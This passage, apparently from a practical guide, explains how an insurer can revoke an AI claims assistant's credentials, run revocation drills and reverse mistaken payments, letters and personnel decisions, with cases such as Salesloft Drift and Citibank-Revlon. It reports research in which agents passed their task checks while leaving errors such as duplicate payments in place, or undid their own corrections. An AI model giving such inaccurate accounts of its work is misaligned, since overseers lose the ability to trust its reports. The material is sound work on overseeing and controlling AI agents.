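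Many services don't respond to the signals. Insinuator inspected tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found that 33 services supported the signals. Even at these services, a token responds to the signals only if the program requests that kind, and Microsoft's own programs regularly requested ordinary tokens. Administrators can see in the sign-in logs which kind a program received.

Coverage is narrower still for software that signs in as itself, as the claims assistant would. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the signals apply only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, and the developer has to opt in. An administrator can trigger a signal by disabling or deleting the software's identity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes another way, marking the application as compromised. This ends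 its current access without the usual wait of 60 to 90 minutes, but the insurer needs a separate access policy to block new sign-ins.

An administrator can't assume that deleting an identity will revoke its access. In *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, Michev describes deleting the identity of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool for trying out requests, and still being able to send requests with its token.

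### Counting the actions that get through

If a system takes r actions an hour and a service needs m minutes to start refusing, the number of further actions is at most

r × m ÷ 60

At 120 actions an hour, this gives:

| Credential and check | Longest delay | Further actions |
|---|---|---|
| Central check at every request | None | 0 |
| Central check, with answers saved for one minute | 1 minute | 2 |
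| 5-minute token that nobody rechecks | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Event signal with Microsoft's longest stated delay for critical events | 15 minutes | 30 |
| 60-minute token that nobody rechecks | 60 minutes | 120 |
| 28-hour token whose event signal never arrives | 28 hours | 3,360 |
| API key that nobody deletes | No limit | No limit |

If the revocation comes at a random moment in a token's life, the average number of actions is half the maximum, or 60 for the 60-minute token and 5 for the 5-minute one. All the token figures assume that the insurer has also revoked the refresh token.

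Microsoft lets tokens last up to 28 hours if they respond to event signals, because it expects the signals to end them when necessary. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. Insinuator found longer-lived tokens at only 7 of the 33 services that support signals, and recommends a sign-in setting that brings the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes. An insurer that uses these services should turn on that setting unless it has tested every signal it relies on.

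### Short lifetimes and revocation lists

An issuer can also publish a list of the credentials it has revoked. Each service downloads the list and refuses any credential on it, so credentials can last a long time and still be revocable. The list works only if every service has a recent copy. A service that can't download one has to choose between refusing all credentials and trusting an old list. Insinuator mentions a proposal for a list of revoked OAuth tokens, but the proposal expired without becoming a standard.

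Websites prove their identity with certificates, and certificate issuers are moving towards shorter lifetimes. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, announced 160-hour certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large issuer, partly to depend less on revocation methods that he calls unreliable. *Let's Encrypt Changes Its Root Certificates on May 13* (webhosting.today, 2026) explains that industry rules don't require these certificates to contain any revocation information because they expire so soon.

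The maximum lifetime of ordinary web certificates is falling too. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), whose rules cover public web certificates, voted to cut it from 398 days to 47. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, gives the steps:

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

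Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, though most of its certificates still last 90.

A certificate lifetime that is short for a website can be far too long for payments. At 120 payments an hour, someone who copied the adapter's certificate and key could make 19,200 payments in 160 hours, so the bank still needs a way to refuse the certificate at once.

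Short lifetimes also mean more renewals, and each one can fail. A 47-day certificate needs about eight renewals a year, and a 5-minute token needs at least 288 a day. Suppose programs normally renew a token halfway through its life, and the insurer's authorization server goes down for 20 minutes. A program with a 60-minute token has at least 30 minutes left when the outage starts, so it keeps running. A program with a 5-minute token stops within five minutes and stays down for at least 15 minutes, which delays 30 or more payments.

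Microsoft tried shorter-lived tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. It chose longer-lived tokens and event signals for revoking them, while web certificate lifetimes are getting shorter. The approaches probably differ because Microsoft runs both the token issuer and many of the services that must refuse revoked tokens, so it can send signals between them, but a certificate issuer can't reach every browser.

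The insurer can choose a token lifetime by deciding how many further actions it could tolerate after revoking access. If the limit is 10 payments and the bank can't check tokens centrally, the tokens should last five minutes. The insurer then needs a backup authorization server and an alarm for failed renewals.

### Credentials that outlive their parent

Revoking the assistant's own credentials may leave others that it or its users created:

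| Credential | Why it still works | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant starts a second agent to compare photographs and gets it a token | The server may not cancel related tokens | Record which credential each token came from, and set it to expire no later than that credential |
| An engineer copied an API key into a test script | Anyone who has the key can use it | Delete the key at the service that accepts it, and create a new one |
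| A nightly job issues towing refunds from its own account | The job doesn't use the assistant's credentials | List the job under the same system approval, and disable both accounts |
| An officer connected a mailbox to an outside company that schedules letters | The outside company holds its own refresh token | Withdraw the permission in the mail system |

A sub-agent should also get fewer permissions than the assistant. An agent that only compares photographs doesn't need to send payments, so its token shouldn't allow them. If the insurer misses that token during a revocation, the damage will be smaller.

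Revoking a credential can interrupt a job partway through. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, documentation for software that manages user accounts, warns that long-running operations fail if someone disables the identity they use. If the nightly job has paid 25 of 40 refunds when this happens, the refunds' one-use identifiers stop it from paying those 25 again, provided the identifiers are kept when the credential changes.

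#### Identities for agents

Standards for delegation between AI agents are less developed. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's profile covers "human or robotic users", but none of its eight messages is for reporting that one program has passed its rights to another. A revocation message can apply to every session that matches a description, such as a particular user and device. It might therefore cover sub-agents if their sessions carried the parent's identity, but the insurer would have to arrange that itself.

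Companies are also building their own systems. Entra Diff (2026), which tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, lists access policies for "agent identities" (separate accounts for AI agents). An agent identity can have an owner, either a person or another software identity, who handles its technical administration. A group can't be an owner, so the insurer would need to name a new one when an owner leaves.

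Revocation is easier if the assistant has its own identity, because the insurer can disable the assistant alone. If the assistant signed in as a claims officer, disabling that account would also lock the officer out, perhaps while the officer was trying to pay urgent claims manually.

### The Salesloft Drift revocation

In August 2025, a security breach forced several companies to revoke credentials on a large scale. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, a chatbot for its customers' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and to other services. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) and Salesloft's *Trust Center* give this sequence:

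| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all active access and refresh tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables the Drift connection, so customers can't reconnect |
| 28 August, later that day | Salesforce disables every other Salesloft connection; Google revokes the tokens for Drift's email connection and disables Drift's link to Google Workspace |
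| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 7 September | Salesforce allows Salesloft's connections again, except Drift |
| 16 September | Drift returns, with some connections still off |

The companies could cancel all the tokens for one connection in a single day, but they took much longer to work out which connections were affected. At first, Salesloft indicated that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Eight days after the first revocation, Larsen and colleagues reported that other connections were affected, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. If the insurer finds that one of the adapter's credentials was stolen, it should revoke every credential stored in the same place without waiting for evidence about each one.

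Revoking API keys took more work than revoking OAuth tokens. Salesloft could invalidate the tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers had created the API keys in other companies' services. Each customer had to look up its connections in Drift's settings, then revoke the old key at each service and create a new one.

The wider cut-off on 28 August also stopped Salesloft's main product from exchanging data with Salesforce, although Salesloft reported no evidence of malicious activity there. For about ten days, the product couldn't record sales activity in Salesforce or import records from it. Automated rules that depended on updates from Salesforce didn't run, and sales forecasts were unavailable or out of date.

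Salesloft's AI agents kept working from the customer records from before the cut-off. This would be dangerous at the insurer because, if the assistant lost access to the claims database but kept a saved copy of the files, it could go on drafting letters without seeing any new estimates. The assistant should stop drafting when it can't read the current file.

Restoring the connections took time too. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) reports that staff had to help each customer reconcile its data before the two systems could exchange records again. Salesloft closed the incident on 29 October, more than seven weeks after Salesforce lifted the block.

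### A revocation drill

The insurer can practise revoking credentials to measure how quickly its services stop accepting them. It should start with a test copy of the assistant that uses the same kinds of credential, because the bank might take days to replace a real certificate.

1. List every route by which the assistant, its sub-agents, scheduled jobs and outside connections can act. The dependency list is a starting point, but each service's own list of active keys and connections may show others.
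2. Choose a harmless action for each route, such as moving one cent between two of the insurer's own accounts or sending a letter to a test mailbox. It should need the same permission as the real action, because a service may refuse to show a balance but still accept a payment.
3. Get a fresh access token for each route that uses one, and start attempting the action every 10 seconds. A token that was about to expire anyway would make the result look better than it is.
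4. Revoke the credentials, with the staff and instructions that the insurer would use in an emergency, and note the time.
5. Record when each route first refuses, then keep trying for at least another 10 minutes. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that some servers may learn of a revocation before others, so a later attempt could still succeed.
6. Try to get a new access token with each refresh token.
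7. Restore access and time that as well. Microsoft gives typical delays of 15 minutes for SharePoint and Teams, and 35 to 40 minutes for Exchange, when an administrator re-enables an account soon after disabling it.

The server's reply to the revocation request can't replace these attempts. Under the OAuth standard, a server also reports success when it receives an invalid token, so a request with a mistyped token would appear to have worked. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the insurer has to assume the token still works and try again.

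The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Route | Time until it refuses | Further actions at 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Payments through the adapter, with a central check | At the first attempt | 0 |
| Changes to the claims database, with a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 120 |
| Photograph sub-agent, with a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Nightly refund job, with its own API key | Still working after 2 hours | 240 so far |
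| Outside company that schedules letters | Still working after 2 hours | 240 so far |

If the committee's limit is 10 further actions, three of the five routes fail. The claims database needs tokens that expire sooner or a central check. The emergency instructions probably left out the refund job's key and the outside company's permission, so someone should add both and run the drill again. The insurer should also repeat the drill whenever it connects a new service.

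## Reversing payments, messages and personnel decisions

Neither stopping the assistant nor reinstalling the old payment adapter brings back the 70 payments that went out with garbled account numbers.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on agents that have to change course partway through a task, distinguishes between restoring the agent's context and restoring the outside world. The context is everything the agent has read and concluded so far. Because it is only data, software can always return it to an earlier point. In the outside world, an undo may work only partly or not at all, depending on the action.

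Restoring only the agent can cause new damage. If the engineers return the assistant to a copy saved at 9:55, it has no record of the payments made since then and may propose them again. The insurer should therefore keep its list of completed payments and already used single-use identifiers where a rollback cannot change it.

### Classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and give each a default rule for approval. With examples from the insurer, they are:

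| Class | Test | Example | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a repair estimate | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Moving a claim to another officer's list | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Refunding a towing fee while the repair payment is still to come, so the insurer can deduct any error from it | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
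| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside organisation or unlimited effort | Paying $4,800 into a claimant's bank account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a medical report to a repair shop | Never without explicit authorisation |

Bhadane and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. In their design, an action's class determines how much doubt is acceptable. Doubt that would only lead to closer monitoring of a reversible action is enough to send an irreversible one to a reviewer. An engineer keeps the list of classes, and the agent can't change it.

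The insurer has to set the class before anyone approves the action, because the class determines who should approve it and how carefully. If the insurer waited until after a mistake, the team responsible would have a reason to describe the damage as easy to repair. The timing also matters because some actions can be undone only if the software saves the earlier state first. Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation put an action in a milder class if it promises to save a copy, but the stricter class applies unless the software confirms the copy before the action runs.

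Assigning classes is harder than it may seem from the table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools from 20 servers, and Sufi then reviewed a sample with the help of AI suggestions. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count incidental notifications, such as an automatic email sent when a record changes. The insurer should treat its own first list as a draft and try each supposed undo on a test claim.

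#### Later work by other people

Undoing an agent's change can also erase work that someone else did later. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. Software that merged the two sets of changes kept the colleague's paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, the software stopped and left the file unchanged.

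The same happened in a database when an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but the new row was lost. If the insurer restored last night's copy of its claims database, it would lose every estimate that had arrived since. It should reverse individual changes instead, and ask a person before undoing a change to a record that someone has since edited.

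### Sagas

Database researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. A database normally locks the records that a transaction uses until the transaction finishes, so a transaction that lasts for hours holds up others that need the same records. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, so that other transactions can run in between. Either the whole sequence finishes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that were completed.

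Call the steps T1, T2 and T3, and the compensating steps C1 and C2. If T3 fails, the system runs:

T1, T2, C2, C1

Steps are undone in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. After a car is damaged, an insurer might book a hire car, order a new door and then pay the repair shop. If the payment fails because the shop has closed down, the insurer returns the door and then cancels the hire car. It helps to put the step that is hardest to reverse last, so that if an earlier step fails, only easier ones need undoing.

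#### When others have acted on the result

Other people can see each step of a saga before the whole sequence is complete, so they may rely on a step that the system later reverses. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The shop's policy has to determine whether to cancel the order and remove the name, and whether the customer gets a refund or store credit.

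Korth and colleagues want compensation to leave other people's later work intact, so they don't promise a return to the original state. They judge the result against what would have happened if the mistaken transaction had never taken place and everyone else had carried on. This standard is useful for the insurer too. If it pays a claimant $2,400 too much and the claimant spends it on a better replacement car, demanding the whole sum at once could leave the claimant worse off than if the insurer had paid correctly, so a repayment plan comes closer to the standard.

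#### When the compensation fails

The compensating step can also fail. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site for software designers, gives the example of a bank that reverses a credit after the account's owner has withdrawn the money. The bank then has to take the account balance below zero or try to collect the debt.

Korth and colleagues require a compensating transaction to finish once the decision to start it has been made. Software can't guarantee this when another company has to cooperate. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction* recommends recording progress, so that the software can resume where it failed, and designing each step so that running it twice does no harm. When only a person can repair the failure, the software should raise an alert with the details.

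The insurer also has to decide who approves the compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats permission for an action as including permission to compensate for it if its conditions stop being true. This works well for cancelling a hire car that nobody has collected, but it is too broad for taking $4,800 back from a claimant, because that decision could itself be wrong. The insurer should approve compensating steps in advance only if they are cheap and harmless.

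### Undo for AI agents

Sagas usually rely on programmers knowing the order of the steps beforehand. An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so a person or a program has to find the compensating action for each step during the task.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. According to *POLAR* (2026), a language model in SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task, and the software runs them in reverse order after a failure. *POLAR* also describes STRATUS, in which an "undo agent" keeps a list of completed actions and can reverse them if a measure of severity gets worse.

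*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software, where possible, to reverse an agent's actions. RAC logs every tool call and pairs it with another tool that can reverse it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". The developer can supply the pairs, or a language model can suggest them. After an error, RAC retries the call, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and calls the paired tool for each completed step, using details such as the booking reference.

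The researchers gave each system three attempts at tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention:

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails, so the first two need cancelling | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

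With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, none of the four completed the flight task in three attempts. The comparison with SagaLLM is rough because three attempts are very few and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it.

A more serious weakness for an insurer is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating tool. A tool that posts letters would therefore count as harmless because a posted letter can't be recalled. Waghmare and Sufi's software instead treats an unrecognised action as irreversible, which is the safer default.

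#### Agents that repair their own mistakes

A company could tell the agent to fix what it did instead of building undo software. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well this works, using 129 mistakes that agents had made in simulated customer service, office and app tasks. Twelve models continued from the moment after each mistake, with four levels of help.

Without help, the models corrected 2% of the mistakes. Telling them that something was wrong, or even which action was wrong, did not change that figure. A repair plan raised it to 11%, but only 5% of attempts both repaired the damage and met the other requirements, such as finishing the task. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of its attempts without help and 27% with a plan.

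Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 mistakes were impossible to fix, found a working fix for 57, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. Even when they had a working fix and gave the models a plan, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time in the two sets of tasks it attempted.

The results also show why an insurer can't rely on an agent's report that it has finished. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 attempts that passed the task's own test left the original mistake in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. In another set, 13 of the 84 attempts that used a plan to correct a mistake later undid the correction. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) found that agents operating a computer through its screen rarely try to recover unless prompted and aren't good at it.

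For the insurer's assistant, people should write the repair plan in advance, software should carry it out where it can, and someone should check the result against the bank's records. The assistant can help by drafting letters or listing affected claims.

### Payments

How easily the insurer can get money back depends on how it paid:

| Payment | When it is final | Who must agree to a return | Time limit |
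|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | Within seconds | Normally the recipient | The bank can ask, but asking in time doesn't guarantee a return |
| US wire transfer | When the recipient's bank accepts it | The recipient's bank, which will usually want its customer's consent | No deadline gives the sender a right to the money |
| Euro credit transfer | When it reaches the recipient's account | The recipient | 10 bank working days to request the return of a duplicate or technical error |
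| Card payment | The cardholder can dispute it afterwards | Nobody, if the dispute meets the card network's rules | Often about 120 days |

The US Federal Reserve has acknowledged that instant payments make fraud harder to prevent because they can't be reversed, according to PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud*. Instant payment helps an insurance claimant who needs a car today, but the recipient of a mistaken payment can spend it before the insurer notices.

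The euro deadline comes from SAP, whose banking software handles such requests. If the recipient doesn't agree, the software sends back a refusal. French banks also have a procedure for reversing many transfers at once. According to CFONB (2025), the French banking standards body, it covers duplicates and technical faults that produced wrong account details or amounts. It applies only to errors by banks and other payment companies, so it wouldn't cover the insurer's garbled account numbers, which the insurer's own adapter caused. Even if it did, the recipients would have to consent.

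Card disputes are more generous because they protect the payer. They would help the insurer only with bills it pays by card, such as a repair shop's duplicate charge.

#### Citibank and Revlon

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. By mistake, it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan. Three people had approved the payment, believing that the settings they had chosen would keep the larger sum inside the bank.

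Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, roughly 44% of the total, but others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, a court ruled that those lenders could keep the money because Revlon owed it to them. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

A stranger who receives a claimant's $4,800 has a much weaker legal case than those lenders, since nobody owed the stranger anything. But Citibank knew who its recipients were and could afford a long lawsuit. Suing over $4,800 could easily cost the insurer more than it would recover.

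#### When the bank's reply gets lost

If the bank's reply gets lost, the insurer can't tell whether the payment went through, so it can also pay twice by repeating the request.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when an external system completes an action, such as a wire transfer or subscription renewal, but the confirmation is withheld. Two small open models, instructed to retry after errors, duplicated the action in 53% of trials. On the five of 12 tasks where the receiving system did not block repeats, they duplicated it in all 400 trials.

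Two newer commercial models did no better, with duplicates in 66% and 51% of trials. For these models, Sah and colleagues compared three ways to handle the missing reply. The percentages cover only trials in which the agent could do the task when nothing went wrong:

| Method | Correct recoveries |
|---|---|
| Retry | 21% |
| Retry with an identifier, which only some of the receiving systems check | 33% |
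| Retry with an identifier that every receiving system checks | 97% |

The identifier therefore protects the insurer only if the bank refuses a second request with the same identifier. The insurer should ask the bank whether it does, then test this by sending one cent twice with the same identifier.

Another method is to look up an action's result before retrying it. In tests on four tasks, this raised correct recoveries from 43% to 75%. When the failure came in the middle of an action, it recovered only 26%, while retrying blindly recovered none. The rate was low because in three of the four tasks the lookup couldn't show the half-finished work or the agent had no way to repair it.

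Someone should look up the payment by the insurer's own reference number. If the bank shows it as paid, the software records that and stops. If the bank shows nothing, the request may still be on its way, so the insurer should wait until the bank confirms that it won't process the request. Any retry should carry the same bank identifier as the first attempt, in case the bank's confirmation is wrong.

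### Messages

An email program's recall function typically works only if the recipient uses the same company's mail system and hasn't opened the message. Once a letter has reached a claimant or an outside company, the insurer can ask the recipient to delete it but can't make them forget what they read. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately sending content to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

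A correction can still limit what people do because of the message. How much it helps depends on how fast it arrives and whether it reaches the same people.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which said that it was not a drill. An employee had sent it during an exercise, apparently believing that the attack was real. About five minutes later, the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from going to more phones but didn't notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20, but didn't send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

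The Federal Communications Commission's investigation found that the agency had no plan for handling a false alert and no correction ready to send. Staff had to write one and work out which kind of message they were allowed to use. In the meantime, people took shelter and said goodbye to their families, which no later message could undo.

The insurer faces smaller versions of this problem. Suppose the assistant sends 200 claimants letters that wrongly refuse their claims. Stopping the mail system helps only those whose letters haven't left. For the rest, the insurer should draft a correction in advance, name the people who can send it, and save the list of recipients with every batch.

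The correction should go out by the same route as the original. It should identify the letter it replaces, explain the error in a sentence and tell the claimant what to do now. It should restore anything the claimant lost because of the first letter. If a claimant had 30 days to appeal and the correction arrives on day 20, the period should start again. Claimants who paid for repairs themselves because of the refusal should get that money back.

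A correction is less useful when the message revealed something private. If the assistant sent a medical report to a repair shop, the insurer can ask the shop to delete it and confirm the deletion in writing. The request mustn't repeat the medical details, because that would disclose them again. The insurer should also tell the claimant exactly what the shop saw.

### Personnel decisions

A mistaken dismissal or rejection affects someone's income, reputation and plans, and each remedy repairs only part of the damage:

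| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | The job or account, and future pay | Lost income, and possibly a bad relationship with the manager |
| Back pay | Income lost between the decision and the remedy | Debts, missed rent and a lost home |
| Corrected records | A fair chance in later decisions by the same employer | Copies that other organisations hold |
| Notice to third parties | The person's standing with those who heard the accusation | Decisions that they have already made |

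A worker who earned $4,000 a month and was out of that job for five months lost $20,000 in wages. If the worker earned $6,000 elsewhere in that time, many legal systems would reduce the back pay to $14,000. Neither sum covers the interest on a loan the worker took out to pay rent, so the employer should ask about such costs separately.

The employer should correct the records even if the worker doesn't want the job back. If a dismissal for suspected fraud stays in the data, a tool that ranks former staff for rehiring could reject the same person years later. The employer should also correct any data it used to train or test the tool.

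Job applicants are harder to compensate, because someone else usually has the job by the time the employer finds the error. That person did nothing wrong, and their hiring is like what Korth and colleagues call a "dependent transaction". If the retailer's ranking tool wrongly kept an applicant off a shortlist of five, it is also unclear whether she would have been hired. The retailer could interview her for the next vacancy and compensate her for the lost chance.

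#### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU has written some of these remedies into law for people who find work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, gives them four protections when software makes or supports a decision about them:

- Human decision: a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm.
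- Explanation and review: the platform must explain such decisions, and give written reasons for the most serious ones by the day they take effect. If the worker asks for a review, a reasoned written answer is due within two weeks.
- Rectification: if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, and within two weeks at most.
- Compensation: if correction isn't possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation for the damage.

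The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions, which can include changing the software or ending its use. A remedy for one worker can therefore affect the system's approval. If reviews keep overturning the same kind of decision, the platform should suspend the approval for that use.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform, although courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies throughout the EU and restricts important decisions that software makes alone.

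#### The Uber drivers

In 2020, drivers sued Uber under the GDPR for closing their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, though the drivers denied committing any. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the staff's role had been largely symbolic, so the decisions counted as automated.

The court ordered Uber to explain how it had made the decisions. That gave the drivers a way to challenge the accusation, but the order didn't reopen their accounts or replace their lost earnings. In October 2023, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

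Under the directive, drivers in the same position should be able to get a decision corrected or receive compensation in much less than three years. That depends on how countries apply the requirement for a human decision. If a reviewer confirms every closure that the software proposes, the worker gains little. An employer can test its reviewers with deliberate errors, as the insurer tests its officers.

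### The look-back procedure

When an approval turns out to have been invalid, the organisation has to go back through everything that it allowed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find every decision made under the approval. The period starts when the approval became invalid, which may be long before anyone noticed. The search should include refusals as well as payments, because people who were wrongly refused may never complain.
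2. Decide each case again. Someone with the right authority should do this from the original documents, without seeing the first answer, and also check whether anything has changed since.
3. Rank the wrong decisions by harm. Lost housing, medical care or income comes before inconvenience, whatever the amount.
4. Notify the people affected. They need to know what went wrong, what the organisation will do and how to object.
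5. Provide the remedy, and check that it arrived. A case is closed when the money is in the right account or the record is correct, not when someone has issued an instruction.

The first step depends on records made before anything goes wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects such as payments rarer still. An agent can trace the consequences of a bad record only if it noted which records it relied on when it took each action. Most of the systems surveyed had no way to list the decisions that needed repair. The insurer's approval records already contain this information for payments, as long as the insurer also keeps the bank's reference for each one.

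An organisation with thousands of cases to decide again should first rank them roughly, so that the people in most need don't wait longest. It should also review the decisions that a person signed. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed 40,195 accusations the software had made alone and found 85% of them wrong. Staff had taken part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong too. A review limited to the fully automated cases would have missed almost 10,000 false accusations.

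#### The 70 payments

The committee requires a comparison of payments with approval records before a restart. Suppose it confirms that exactly 70 payments were sent to the wrong account numbers. The bank rejected 14 because the accounts did not exist, and the other 56 reached strangers. At an average of $2,000 each, those 56 payments total $112,000.

Officers can decide these cases again quickly because the fault didn't affect their decisions, and they had approved the right amounts for the right people. An officer only needs to confirm that each claim has no new estimate or fraud hold, then approve a new payment with a new one-use identifier. If the assistant had misread the photographs instead, officers would have to work through all 70 claims without its drafts, which would take 35 hours at 30 minutes each.

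The insurer needs one ranking for paying claimants again, starting with those who have no car. It needs another for recovering the money, starting with the largest payments, because the recipients may spend more of it with each hour that passes.

The insurer doesn't know who the strangers are, so it has to reach them through the banks. Its message to the strangers should contain only the amount, the date and how to return the money. The claimants already know their payment is late, but they need to know why and when it will arrive.

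The result might look like this, with an invented split between the strangers who cooperate and those who don't:

| Group | Payments | Claimant | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank rejected the payment | 14 | Paid the same day | Stays with the insurer |
| The stranger agrees to return it | 34 | Paid the same day | $68,000 comes back, perhaps after weeks |
| The stranger refuses or can't be found | 22 | Paid the same day | $44,000 to pursue or write off |

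All 70 claimants are still owed their money, whether or not the original payments are returned. If the insurer waited for each return before paying again, 22 people would go without their money because of the insurer's own software. Paying all 70 manually takes about two hours at 36 payments an hour. If the delay cost a claimant something, such as an extra day of car hire, the insurer should pay for that as well.

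### Keeping actions reversible for longer

Cancelling a payment before it leaves is much cheaper than recovering it afterwards. For example, the insurer can hold approved payments for 30 minutes, during which any officer can cancel them. The title of PYMNTS's report indicates that banks can also delay payments on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, to prevent fraud.

A holding period helps only if someone or something checks the payments during it. In the adapter fault, a clerk noticed the problem 30 minutes after the first bad payment. If the clerk noticed it because of the bank's rejections, a 30-minute hold would delay the rejections too. The first bad payment would leave at 10:30, the clerk would notice at 11:00, and 70 payments would go out by 11:05, the same number as without the hold.

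| Measure | Payments to wrong accounts |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| 30-minute hold, with no check | 70, half an hour later |
| 30-minute hold, during which the bank confirms each account's owner | 0, if the bank's check works |
| After each adapter update, send five payments and wait until the bank confirms who received them | 5 |
| Never have more than 20 payments whose recipients the bank hasn't confirmed | 20 |

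The hold has to come after the adapter writes the account number. Otherwise, the check will run while the number is still correct and miss any error the adapter introduces later. The check at dispatch should run when the hold ends.

Staged sending, such as sending five payments first, also suits messages. If the insurer has to write to 2,000 claimants about a new policy, it can send 20 letters, wait two days for calls and then send the rest. An error caught in those two days would need 20 corrections instead of 2,000. Urgent warnings can't wait, so a second person needs to approve their text before they go out.

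The limit of 20 unconfirmed payments works even if nobody is watching, because the software stops by itself. The insurer can set the limit by deciding how much it could bear to lose. If payments average $2,000, a limit of 20 puts at most about $40,000 at risk. On a day with 120 payments an hour, if the bank takes ten minutes to confirm a recipient, about 20 payments will be unconfirmed at any time, so the limit would cause frequent short delays. The insurer could raise the limit to 30 and accept a possible loss of about $60,000, or pay the bank for faster confirmation.

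Employers can hold personnel decisions too. Before closing a worker's account, a company can suspend it for two weeks with full pay while someone who wasn't involved reviews the evidence. For the worker on $4,000 a month, this costs the company about $2,000. If the accusation is wrong, the company avoids months of back pay, and the worker doesn't miss a rent payment. The company should also tell no one else about the accusation until the review is over.
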